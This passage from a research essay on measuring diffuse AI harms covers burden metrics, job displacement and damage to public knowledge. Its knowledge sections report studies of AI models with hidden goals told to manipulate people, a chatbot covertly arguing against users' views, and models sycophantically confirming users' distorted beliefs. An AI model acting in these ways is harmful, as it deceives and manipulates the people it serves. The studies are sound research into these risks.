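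Voorhoeve counts a claim only if a person could decently put their own interest ahead of a stranger's life. Someone could be forgiven for avoiding paraplegia instead of saving the stranger, so that claim counts. Choosing healthy toenails over the stranger's life would be monstrous, so that claim is irrelevant no matter how many people have it.

This test gives Voorhoeve a reason to reject the council's yearly threshold. A condition with a burden of 0.09 DALY a year falls below that threshold, but over 60 years it takes away 5.4 years of healthy life, which is more than anyone is obliged to give up for a stranger. Voorhoeve tentatively suggests a threshold of at most 0.33 DALY, or about four months, over a whole lifetime. A lifetime threshold makes a large difference for diffuse harm. One year of mild anxiety is a burden of 0.03 DALY, so even 80 million cases could not outweigh a death, but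 11 years of it is a burden of 0.33 DALY per person, which reaches the threshold.

It is unclear how many people share these intuitions. Voorhoeve reviews several surveys and calls the evidence low-quality. In Rueger's survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, about 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one young person's life but that no number of headaches could. In a survey of 827 members of the public by Damschroder and colleagues, only about 20% answered similarly, although the smaller harm there was a paralyzed foot, which is much worse than a headache.

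Philosophers have raised serious objections to limits on aggregation. John Broome points out that British hospitals give patients painkillers for headaches and hardly anyone objects, even though the money would eventually cure a few people of severe illnesses. Voorhoeve replies that comfortable patients communicate better with staff and may recover faster, and that a minor ailment sometimes leads to a serious one. Treating everybody is often cheaper than working out in advance who will develop complications.

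Under this reply, the typical theft victim's claim would not count against a life, because a loss of 14 hours is far below four months. But losing $250 may leave a family unable to pay rent. If one victim in 1,000 loses half a year of healthy life because of an eviction or a breakdown, 5,000 people lose 2,500 years between them, slightly more than are lost in the attack. Their claims would count, because half a year exceeds four months, but an assessor who knew only the average loss would miss them.

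A second objection is that limited aggregation can produce circular rankings. Enough headaches might outweigh a broken arm, enough broken arms might outweigh paralysis, and enough cases of paralysis might outweigh a death, yet no number of headaches can outweigh a death. This is a problem for a severity scale, which has to put outcomes in order.

The objection to adding small losses also looks weaker before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the 60 people who die in the attack could be any of the country's 10 million inhabitants, each person's expected loss is about two hours of life, less than the 14 hours that a victim of the theft scheme loses. Voorhoeve considers only how people's lives actually turn out, but accepts that a full theory of fairness should also consider their prospects. People who write safety frameworks have to choose safeguards while all the victims are still unknown,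 so prospects seem especially relevant to that choice.

Voorhoeve's principle is about whom to help, which is a slightly different question from how much has been lost. A person can consistently think that a million headaches are worse in total than one death and still choose to save the life. An assessor could therefore report both the total burden and the part that falls on people who each lose more than, say, four months. Readers who reject unlimited aggregation could use the second figure.

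### Applying burden measures to AI

Few published attempts to calculate DALYs or WELLBYs for AI or other digital harms appear to exist. *AI Harmonics* (2025) comes fairly close. It ranks the severity of harms in a dataset of AI incidents and measures how concentrated harm is among groups such as users, organizations and society. But like MIT's tracker, it starts from individual incidents.

The health effects of AI would be the easiest place to start. To estimate how many DALYs chatbots cause through anxiety, for example, researchers would need the number of anxious users, the severity and duration of their anxiety, and the attributable fraction, the share of that anxiety that would not have occurred without chatbots. The disability weights already exist, and surveys can supply the number of cases. The attributable fraction is much harder to estimate because causation can go in both directions,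 as in Li and colleagues' example of the isolated user.

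## Measuring job displacement

Employment is better documented than most things that a diffuse harm can damage. Employers report their payrolls regularly, so researchers can usually detect a change in the number of jobs within a year. They still disagree about how much of the recent change AI has caused, and job counts do not measure how badly anyone has suffered.

### Exposure, hiring and lost work

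Studies of AI and employment measure several different things, which affect different people:

| What researchers measure | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|
| Exposure: how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up | Nobody yet, and some workers may benefit |
| Jobs lost: employers dismiss people | Dismissed workers and their families |
| Slower hiring: employers fill fewer positions | People looking for a first job or a new one |
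| Lower wages | People who keep their jobs |
| Long-term loss of work: people stay out of work for years or stop looking | Those people, their families, and taxpayers who support them |

Exposure is the easiest to measure because researchers can rate an occupation's tasks without observing any effect on its workers. But highly exposed occupations can still grow. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found in French data that firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI, and that occupations earlier research had classed as replaceable expanded. Employment grew with some uses of AI, such as computer security, and shrank with others, such as administrative processes.

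Slower hiring is a less visible harm than dismissal because an applicant rarely learns that a vacancy would have existed without AI. Long-term loss of work can also be hidden, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for a job and can fall when people give up looking.

### What the 2026 studies found

The best-known American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with that in June 2026.

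The study found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed of five groups of occupations, ranked by exposure to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

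The 19% is a gap between two groups, not a count of lost jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young people also left their jobs less often, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in barely exposed ones. A wave of layoffs would have made departures more common. Base pay did not change in a similar way, so lower wages do not seem to be the main harm so far.

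It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google attributed an earlier version of the result to interest rates. That explanation now looks weaker, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

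Education is a bigger problem. Young people's employment differed by about 18 percentage points between the groups most and least exposed to AI. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference was about 9 points, and the margin of error included zero. Graduates might be struggling for some other reason, or AI might affect them most because it is good at what colleges teach. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their results as causal.

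*You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records to measure employment among 22- to 24-year-olds. In the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The paper describes the fall in hiring as immediate. That timing counts slightly against AI as the cause, since few firms could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months.

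French hiring shows the same pattern. In *Generative AI*, a study published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined permanent contracts. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The drop in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. If this figure covers the whole 28% fall, about 20,000 of those hires would still have been lost if hiring had fallen only as much as in the least exposed occupations.

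The number of young people's contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, so the 75,000 figure does not mean that 75,000 fewer young people have permanent jobs. When fewer people are hired and fewer leave, total employment can stay the same while outsiders find it harder to get in. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

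Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI, where AI is unlikely to be the main reason. The Institut du Québec's *Note de l'emploi* (2026) attributes weak employment in Quebec's vulnerable occupations to interest rates and, more recently, trade tensions. It adds that these occupations also lost more jobs than others during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

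If AI is displacing workers, the effect should appear early in Norway, because 35% of workers there used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers in Norway tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. In the United States, Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found no significant and widespread fall in the hiring of recent college graduates, according to *L'IA devait frapper durement les jeunes diplômés* (Le Fil IA, 2026).

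Some of these results conflict less than they appear to. If a graduate fails to become a programmer and works in a restaurant instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but a study of all graduates may still count that person as employed. The graduate has probably lost income and a career, though less than someone with no work. None of the studies finds a large fall in total employment. The evidence so far points to slower hiring of young people in some countries, though AI's contribution is uncertain. This is a much smaller effect than in the jobs case, where unemployment rises by one percentage point a year for eight years.

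### What losing a job does to people

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. They compared men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who did not. In the year after the layoff, the displaced men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but 20 years later their annual risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase persisted for the rest of his life, a man displaced at 40 would live 1.0 to 1.5 fewer years.

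The increase in the death rate is at first large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. If two in 1,000 men of a certain age would normally die in a year, doubling the rate adds two deaths per 1,000. Most of the lost years of life come from a smaller relative increase that persists into old age, when death rates are much higher.

The estimate is limited to men with long service who lost their jobs while the state's heavy industry was in decline, in a country where many people get health insurance through their employer. It doesn't cover a 23-year-old who never gets hired, but that person may also be at risk. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socioeconomic Decline and Death*, found that Americans who entered the labor market during the deep recession of the early 1980s had higher death rates from their late thirties onward.

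Studies of whole populations can suggest the opposite. *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (Ruhm, 2000) found that total mortality in American states fell slightly when unemployment rose, although suicides increased. This is compatible with the Pennsylvania result because most people keep their jobs in a recession and may benefit from lighter traffic or cleaner air, while those who are laid off suffer. Automation that doesn't reduce production might not bring these benefits.

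Unemployment also damages mental health. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009), a review of several hundred studies, found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. Some of the difference exists because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs.

Unemployment has a large and persistent effect on life satisfaction. *The Origins of Happiness* (Clark, Flèche and colleagues, 2018) estimates that unemployment lowers it by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) uses up to 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans. It finds that, on average, people who had been unemployed did not return completely to their former satisfaction, even after they found work again.

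### The jobs case in DALYs and WELLBYs

In the jobs case, 400,000 more people are out of work by the end of the eighth year, and workers lose 1.8 million worker-years in total. Both estimates of the burden below assume that AI caused the entire rise, so if it caused half, every total would be half as large. They also exclude any loss after the eighth year, except for early deaths, and do not discount future years.

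The low estimate assumes that unemployment rises because hiring slows, and that nobody dies earlier as a result. The high estimate applies the worst Pennsylvania figure to all 400,000 people.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Life lost through early death | None | 1.5 years for each of 400,000 people |
| Extra cases of anxiety per 100 people out of work | 5, all mild | 18, all moderate |
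| Fall in life satisfaction while out of work | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Fall in life satisfaction among 4 million people who keep their jobs but fear for them | None | 0.1 points for eight years |

The 18 extra cases per 100 people are the difference between rates of 34% and 16%. The low figure of five assumes that most of this difference has causes other than job loss. The disability weights are 0.030 for mild anxiety and 0.133 for moderate anxiety. A year of healthy life is valued at 7 WELLBYs, following the UK Treasury. The effect on people who keep their jobs is a guess.

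| Loss | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs from early death | 0 | 400,000 × 1.5 = 600,000 |
| DALYs from anxiety | 1.8 million × 0.05 × 0.030 = 2,700 | 1.8 million × 0.18 × 0.133 ≈ 43,000 |
| **Total DALYs** | **2,700** | **643,000** |
| WELLBYs lost by people out of work | 1.8 million × 0.5 = 900,000 | 1.8 million × 1.0 = 1.8 million |
| WELLBYs lost by people who keep their jobs | 0 | 4 million × 0.1 × 8 = 3.2 million |
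| WELLBYs lost through early death | 0 | 600,000 × 7 = 4.2 million |
| **Total WELLBYs** | **900,000** | **9.2 million** |

The WELLBY totals do not add anxiety separately, because it should already appear in people's lower satisfaction.

The attack does 2,400 DALYs or 16,800 WELLBYs of harm. The jobs case ranges from slightly worse than the attack to about 270 times as bad in DALYs, and from about 54 to 550 times as bad in WELLBYs.

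Almost all of the uncertainty in DALYs comes from early deaths. If one in ten of the 400,000 people lost a long-held job and one year of life, the deaths alone would account for 40,000 DALYs, about 15 times the whole low estimate. To judge how severe displacement is, an assessor therefore needs to know whether firms are dismissing established workers or leaving vacancies unfilled. Payroll data already show which is happening, as in the American and French studies.

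WELLBYs are probably the better measure for this case, since most of what unemployed people lose is not health. The low and high totals differ by a factor of ten, compared with almost 240 for DALYs. But more than a third of the high total comes from tiny losses to people who never lose their jobs. Readers who reject adding up tiny losses without limit could leave that part out, which would reduce the high total to 6.0 million.

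### Why lost wages mislead

Workers in the jobs case lose up to $72 billion in wages. This figure is easier to calculate than either burden measure and fits the financial thresholds in AI policies, but it is a poor guide to how much society has lost.

Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $40,000 a year with software that costs $10,000 and does the same work. The clerk loses $40,000, the software company receives $10,000, and the firm saves $30,000, which it can keep, pay to its remaining staff or pass on to customers. The monetary losses and gains cancel out, so this is a transfer. If the government pays the clerk $15,000 in unemployment benefits, the clerk's loss falls to $25,000 and taxpayers bear the other $15,000.

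The transfer still matters, because $40,000 usually means more to a clerk than to a firm's shareholders. The clerk also loses more than money. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, studied German men and found that most of the fall in their satisfaction when they became unemployed did not come from lost income. Unemployment benefits that replaced all lost pay would therefore leave much of the harm in place.

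New jobs may offset some of the lost ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains that AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase demand for labor. It describes the net effect as uncertain. The growth that Aghion and colleagues found at French firms does not resolve this uncertainty, because a firm that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from a rival that then cuts its staff.

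The new jobs may also go to different people. A dismissed 55-year-old translator gains little when a data center in another region hires electricians. Lower prices help everyone who buys the product, but they help people without an income least, and prices may not fall. In a 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, reported by Genre and Parpais, firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over three years, but did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If the firms are right, most of the gains will go to owners and perhaps to the remaining staff.

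### Gross and net harm

An assessor can count gross harm, which is everything people lose, or net harm, which is those losses minus what they and others gain.

One argument for counting gross harm is that one person's benefit does not undo another's loss unless somebody pays compensation. Another is that sudden and slow harms should be counted the same way. California's law does not subtract a model's benefits from the damage counted toward its $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and nobody would subtract the wages of repair workers from the toll of a bombing. If assessors subtracted benefits only from slow harms, those harms would look milder because of the accounting.

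There are good arguments for counting net harm too. Employers routinely dismiss and hire people, and a dismissed worker who finds an equally good job a month later has lost very little. A gross count over several decades would probably rank the tractor among the worst catastrophes in history, although few people would want to return to farming without it. A government that restricted AI because of the gross figure might also prevent larger benefits.

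But the net total can depend on effects too small for an ordinary survey to detect. Suppose cheaper services raise the life satisfaction of all 10 million people in the country by 0.02 points for eight years. That is a gain of 1.6 million WELLBYs, more than the low estimate of the loss in the jobs case. If that estimate is right, an ordinary survey could not show whether the country was better or worse off overall.

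A reasonable compromise is to subtract only the gains that reach the displaced workers. New jobs, retraining and unemployment benefits reduce the harm to the workers who get them. Gains to shareholders and customers matter when a government decides how to respond to displacement, but they do not reduce the harm to the people who lose their jobs, so an assessor should record them separately.

This rule requires tracking individuals, because the unemployment rate offsets one person's loss with another's gain. If a million people lost their jobs in the jobs case and employers created 600,000 new ones, unemployment would rise by 400,000 whether the new jobs went to the dismissed workers or to people already unemployed. Losing a long-held job raised the Pennsylvania men's death rates, even though many of them later found other work. If all million people lost such jobs and 1.5 years of life each,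 early deaths would account for 1.5 million DALYs, two and a half times the figure in the high estimate.

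## Measuring damage to knowledge and public debate

Nobody keeps records of what people know that compare to employers' records of their staff, so researchers have to ask people, and the results depend on the questions. "Epistemic degradation" also covers four kinds of damage that need separate measures, because a country can suffer one without the others.

### Four kinds of damage

People may believe false things. They may trust unreliable sources or distrust reliable ones. They may lose the skill or habit of checking what they are told. They may also come across a narrower range of sources and views.

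The Reuters Institute (2026), a research center at the University of Oxford, has data on the last three. Its *Digital News Report* draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

| Damage | Indicator | Data source | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Share of adults who answer factual questions correctly | Repeated national surveys | The choice of questions shapes the result |
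| Misplaced trust or distrust | How much more often people follow correct advice than wrong advice | Experiments | Test problems may not resemble news |
| Loss of checking | Unaided test scores after AI use, and how often people open original sources | Randomized trials and the *Digital News Report* | Trials are short, and people misremember their habits |
| Shrinking variety | Effective number of news sources | The *Digital News Report* | It counts outlets and ignores what they publish |

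The level of trust in news is a poor indicator of harm by itself. The University of Oxford reports that 37% of people surveyed in 2026 trusted most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the survey began measuring this in 2015. This is a harm only if the news deserved more trust than it got. Similarly, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 44% of people who use AI chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them, but the survey data don't establish which group judges the chatbots more accurately.

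Figures on how often people check sources are also easy to misread, because they can include people who don't use the tool in question. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so the 4% is almost half of those users.

An assessor can measure the variety of news sources with a formula that economists use to measure competition. The effective number of sources is 1 divided by the sum of the squared audience shares. Ten equally popular outlets have an effective number of 10. If one outlet has 55% of the audience and nine others have 5% each, the number falls to about 3. AI has probably not changed this figure much yet, since only 1% of people call it their main source of news. The formula would count a chatbot that quotes ten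 newspapers as one source, and ten newspapers that reprint the same agency story as ten.

### How far a conversation can shift opinions

Most experiments on AI and public debate test persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular side. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

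The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, and by an estimated 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims.

Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily damage their knowledge, since the new opinion may be better founded than the old one. More worryingly, about 16% of the claims in an average conversation were inaccurate, and the figure was about 30% in the most persuasive combination. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The researchers measured agreement with the political statement,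 so the experiments don't show how many false claims people came to believe.

Newer models can be more persuasive than highly skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In a second study, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, so the advantage seems to come from how much it can write.

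### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from other persuasion, defining it as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. The paper classes an attempt to manipulate as a process harm, whether or not it works, and any resulting damaging change in belief or behavior as an outcome harm.

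Their nine studies at Google had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each study had three groups:

1. Participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
2. Participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive anyone.
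3. Participants did not use AI and read cards that argued for one side.

Afterward, participants stated their views again and chose whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or investing part of their payment.

In the public policy studies, both models strengthened people's beliefs more often than the cards did. The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the other model in 8.8%, but their effects on participants did not differ significantly. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how many people will change their minds.

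The models were most effective in finance and least effective in health, where one of them did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A developer that tested manipulation only on American investors would learn little about Indian patients, so a single severity grade for manipulation across all subjects and countries would be hard to justify.

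Google uses this method to test its models for harmful manipulation. However, the funds, supplements and charities in the studies were fictitious, and King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behavior in the laboratory may not predict behavior outside it. Akbulut and colleagues add that studying conversations with individuals only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies.

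### Distortion in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's view of reality. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe.

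About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distortion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In the most common pattern, the model enthusiastically agreed with what the user already believed rather than inventing anything. These beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking, so many of these cases probably have little to do with public debate. Still, about 5% of conversations on society and culture had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which includes distortion but also handing moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI.

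The study by Sharma and colleagues is one of the few that grade epistemic harm on an ordered scale, but it grades conversations rather than their results. They found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, such as a user acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound because users may never return to report what happened. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and confusing "moderate" with "severe" would still fall within that margin.

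The number of people involved is also unknown. At 76,000 a day, a chatbot would have about 28 million such conversations a year. If each affected user had 30 of them, there would be about 900,000 affected users. If each had 300, there would be about 90,000, though they would probably be much worse off.

### Reliance and the habit of checking

The best recent evidence on lost skills comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports randomized trials with 1,222 people in the US. In the first trial, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant available and then, without warning, had to solve three more alone. They got 57% of these right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone from the start.

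That gap was probably too large. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the unassisted group but not those who had got through with the AI's help. In a second trial, they screened participants with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the unassisted group. Most of it came from participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores, although the groups had started out at a similar level.

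Both trials took about 15 minutes, and no one knows whether the effect grows over years of use or wears off by the next day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a longer study, in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumors without AI three months after they began using it, but describes the research as being at an early stage. Earlier tools give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills.

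For public debate, whether people notice when an AI is wrong matters more than fractions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave let participants consult a chatbot while solving reasoning problems, and secretly made some of its answers wrong. The study included three experiments with more than 1,300 people (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants got about 46% of the answers right without help, 71% with access to a chatbot that was right, and 31% with access to one that was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

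In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. This gap of roughly ten points directly measures misplaced trust, because people who could tell good advice from bad would show a much larger gap. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when the chatbot was wrong.

### When AI improves what people know

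Several experiments have found that AI leaves people better informed. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran trials with 2,858 people in Britain, who researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Afterward, both groups believed more true statements and fewer false ones, with similar gains in each group. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that this held even when researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found similar results in the US when they compared ChatGPT with Google on crime rates and vaccine safety.

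Chatbots can also correct beliefs about other people. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans estimated what supporters of the other party thought about environmental policy, then spent ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of that party. Afterward, their estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt warmer toward the other side.

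These results are compatible with the persuasion experiments, because a person who looks something up usually wants the truth, and a model that has not been instructed to argue for a side will mostly supply it. The British trials suggest that voters who use a chatbot instead of a search engine end up knowing about as much, while those who would otherwise have looked up nothing learn more. None of these trials tested the effect of replacing years of newspaper reading with chatbots.

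### From one conversation to a whole society

An experiment measures what a conversation does to the people who have it. To estimate the harm to a society, an assessor has to multiply several quantities:

Harm = population × reach × effect × persistence × consequence

- Reach is the share of the population that has such a conversation.
- Effect is the change it makes in what those people believe.
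- Persistence is the share of the effect that lasts until it matters, for instance until election day.
- Consequence is the harm that follows from each changed belief.

How much a persuasive chatbot changes opinion can depend heavily on how often its arguments reach people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a working chatbot they had built. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved by about one percentage point, and the margin of error included zero. A single open attempt to persuade people in a survey moved support by 21 points.

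The quiet version had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% had still never seen it by the end. Outside experiments, too, people mostly use AI for practical political tasks. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages. An organization that wants to reach more voters has to pay to do so. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates the full cost at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, somewhat less than the $100 for a traditional campaign.

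In the knowledge case, the share of adults who correctly answer basic questions about an election falls from 70% to 55% in five years. If 8 million of the country's 10 million people are adults, 1.2 million more adults now answer incorrectly. The table shows how much of this decline chatbots could explain if all of them were trying to mislead voters.

| Input | Value | What is known |
|---|---|---|
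| Adults | 8 million | A census would supply this |
| Reach | 13% | Share of eligible British voters who sought election information from AI in the week before the 2024 vote. The reach of misleading chatbots is unknown |
| Effect | 15.9 points | The most persuasive AI's estimated effect on opinions. The effect on knowledge of election facts is unknown |
| Persistence | 0.4 | Between 36% and 42% of the effect on opinions remained after a month. Persistence over five years is unknown |
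| Consequence | No value | Unknown |

The reach figure comes from a survey by Luettgau and colleagues, and the effect and persistence figures come from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Treating a shift of 15.9 points in average opinion as 15.9% of people losing a correct belief is crude, but no better figure seems to exist.

The result is 8 million × 0.13 × 0.159 × 0.4, or about 66,000 people, which accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the 15-point fall. Even if every adult had one such conversation, the fall would be only 6.4 points. Repeated conversations might do more, but Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that their chatbot's effect grew from week to week. And if the chatbots simply answered questions, as in the British trials, they would have raised the score.

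So persuasion by chatbots is unlikely to explain most of such a fall, at least at this level of use. That level could change quickly. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, although Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports no rise in the UK or the US. AI could also lower the score in ways the calculation leaves out, for example if fabricated videos spread on social media or if local newspapers close because readers no longer visit their websites.

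#### What a wrong answer costs

Consequence is the hardest input to estimate because researchers cannot infer what people will do from how far their opinions have moved. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

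Many false claims have no serious consequences. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 claims checked by the charity Full Fact that involved, or may have involved, AI. They judged that 46 could contribute to substantive harm, such as unrest or financial loss. Of the other 66, 17 were only slightly inaccurate, 19 concerned trivial subjects and 24 had too few believers to cause such harm. In the last six, believers lacked the means or the motive to act.

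Consequences are even harder to predict in elections, because the harm is not proportional to the number of misinformed voters. Suppose 5.6 million people vote, and one in ten of the 1.2 million newly misinformed adults switches from one candidate to the other. Those 120,000 switches change the margin by 240,000 votes, or 4.3 percentage points. That could reverse a close result but not a landslide. If the errors favored both candidates equally, the switches would cancel out.

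An assessor can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking about facts that people use for a known purpose. If wrong answers about the election date cause one in 20 of the 1.2 million people not to vote, the assessor can count 60,000 lost votes as harm, whoever wins.

An assessor needs to know reach and persistence to predict harm from a test of a model, but not to grade a fall that a survey has already recorded. The 15-point fall includes everyone whose knowledge got worse, for whatever reason. To grade the knowledge case, the assessor still needs to know what the wrong answers lead to.

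### Who decides what is true

A serious objection to grading public knowledge is that somebody has to write the list of true beliefs against which people are graded. A government could fill the list with facts that make it look good and call its critics misinformed. An AI developer could do the same, and could also train its models to give the answers on its list. Even a list without errors can be biased, for example if it covers only crimes by immigrants or only crimes against them.

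One way to avoid partisan disputes over the questions is to ask only about election procedure, such as when the election is, who may vote and which offices are up for election. Supporters of every party can accept the answers, and a panel drawn from rival parties could veto any question it thought unfair. This would work for measuring basic knowledge of elections, but it would miss false beliefs about crime, vaccines or the economy, which may do more harm.

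Another approach is to measure calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. When well-calibrated people say they are 80% sure of a set of answers, about 80% of those answers are right. In the knowledge case, 55% of adults answer correctly. If their average confidence is 60%, they are overconfident by five points and may look up the answer before they vote. At 90%, they are overconfident by 35 points and probably won't. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured knowledge and confidence separately in 397 political conversations with a chatbot, which shows that researchers can collect the necessary data.

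Assessors still need correct answers to measure calibration, but they can more freely choose uncontroversial questions because they are testing whether people know the limits of their knowledge. They can also ask for predictions, such as next quarter's unemployment rate, which official statistics will settle later. But people who know nothing and admit it are perfectly calibrated, so assessors would have to report calibration alongside knowledge.

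Researchers can also measure the accuracy of people's beliefs about other citizens without deciding which side is right on a disputed issue. For example, they can ask Americans what the other party's supporters think about the environment, then compare the estimates with a survey of those supporters.

Assessors can also judge how a model argues, regardless of which side it takes. Google's count of manipulative tactics does this, as would a test of whether people open a source before repeating a claim. But these judgments can also be political. For example, a flood warning appeals to fear, and whether it is manipulative depends partly on whether a flood is coming.

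These measures make the objection much weaker, but none resolves it completely. The remaining worry is mostly about power, and it is stronger when the body that grades public knowledge can also punish speech or change what a chatbot tells its users. A statistics office or university that publishes its questions and has no authority over speech or chatbot answers would be a safer choice.

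## Measuring the erosion of institutions

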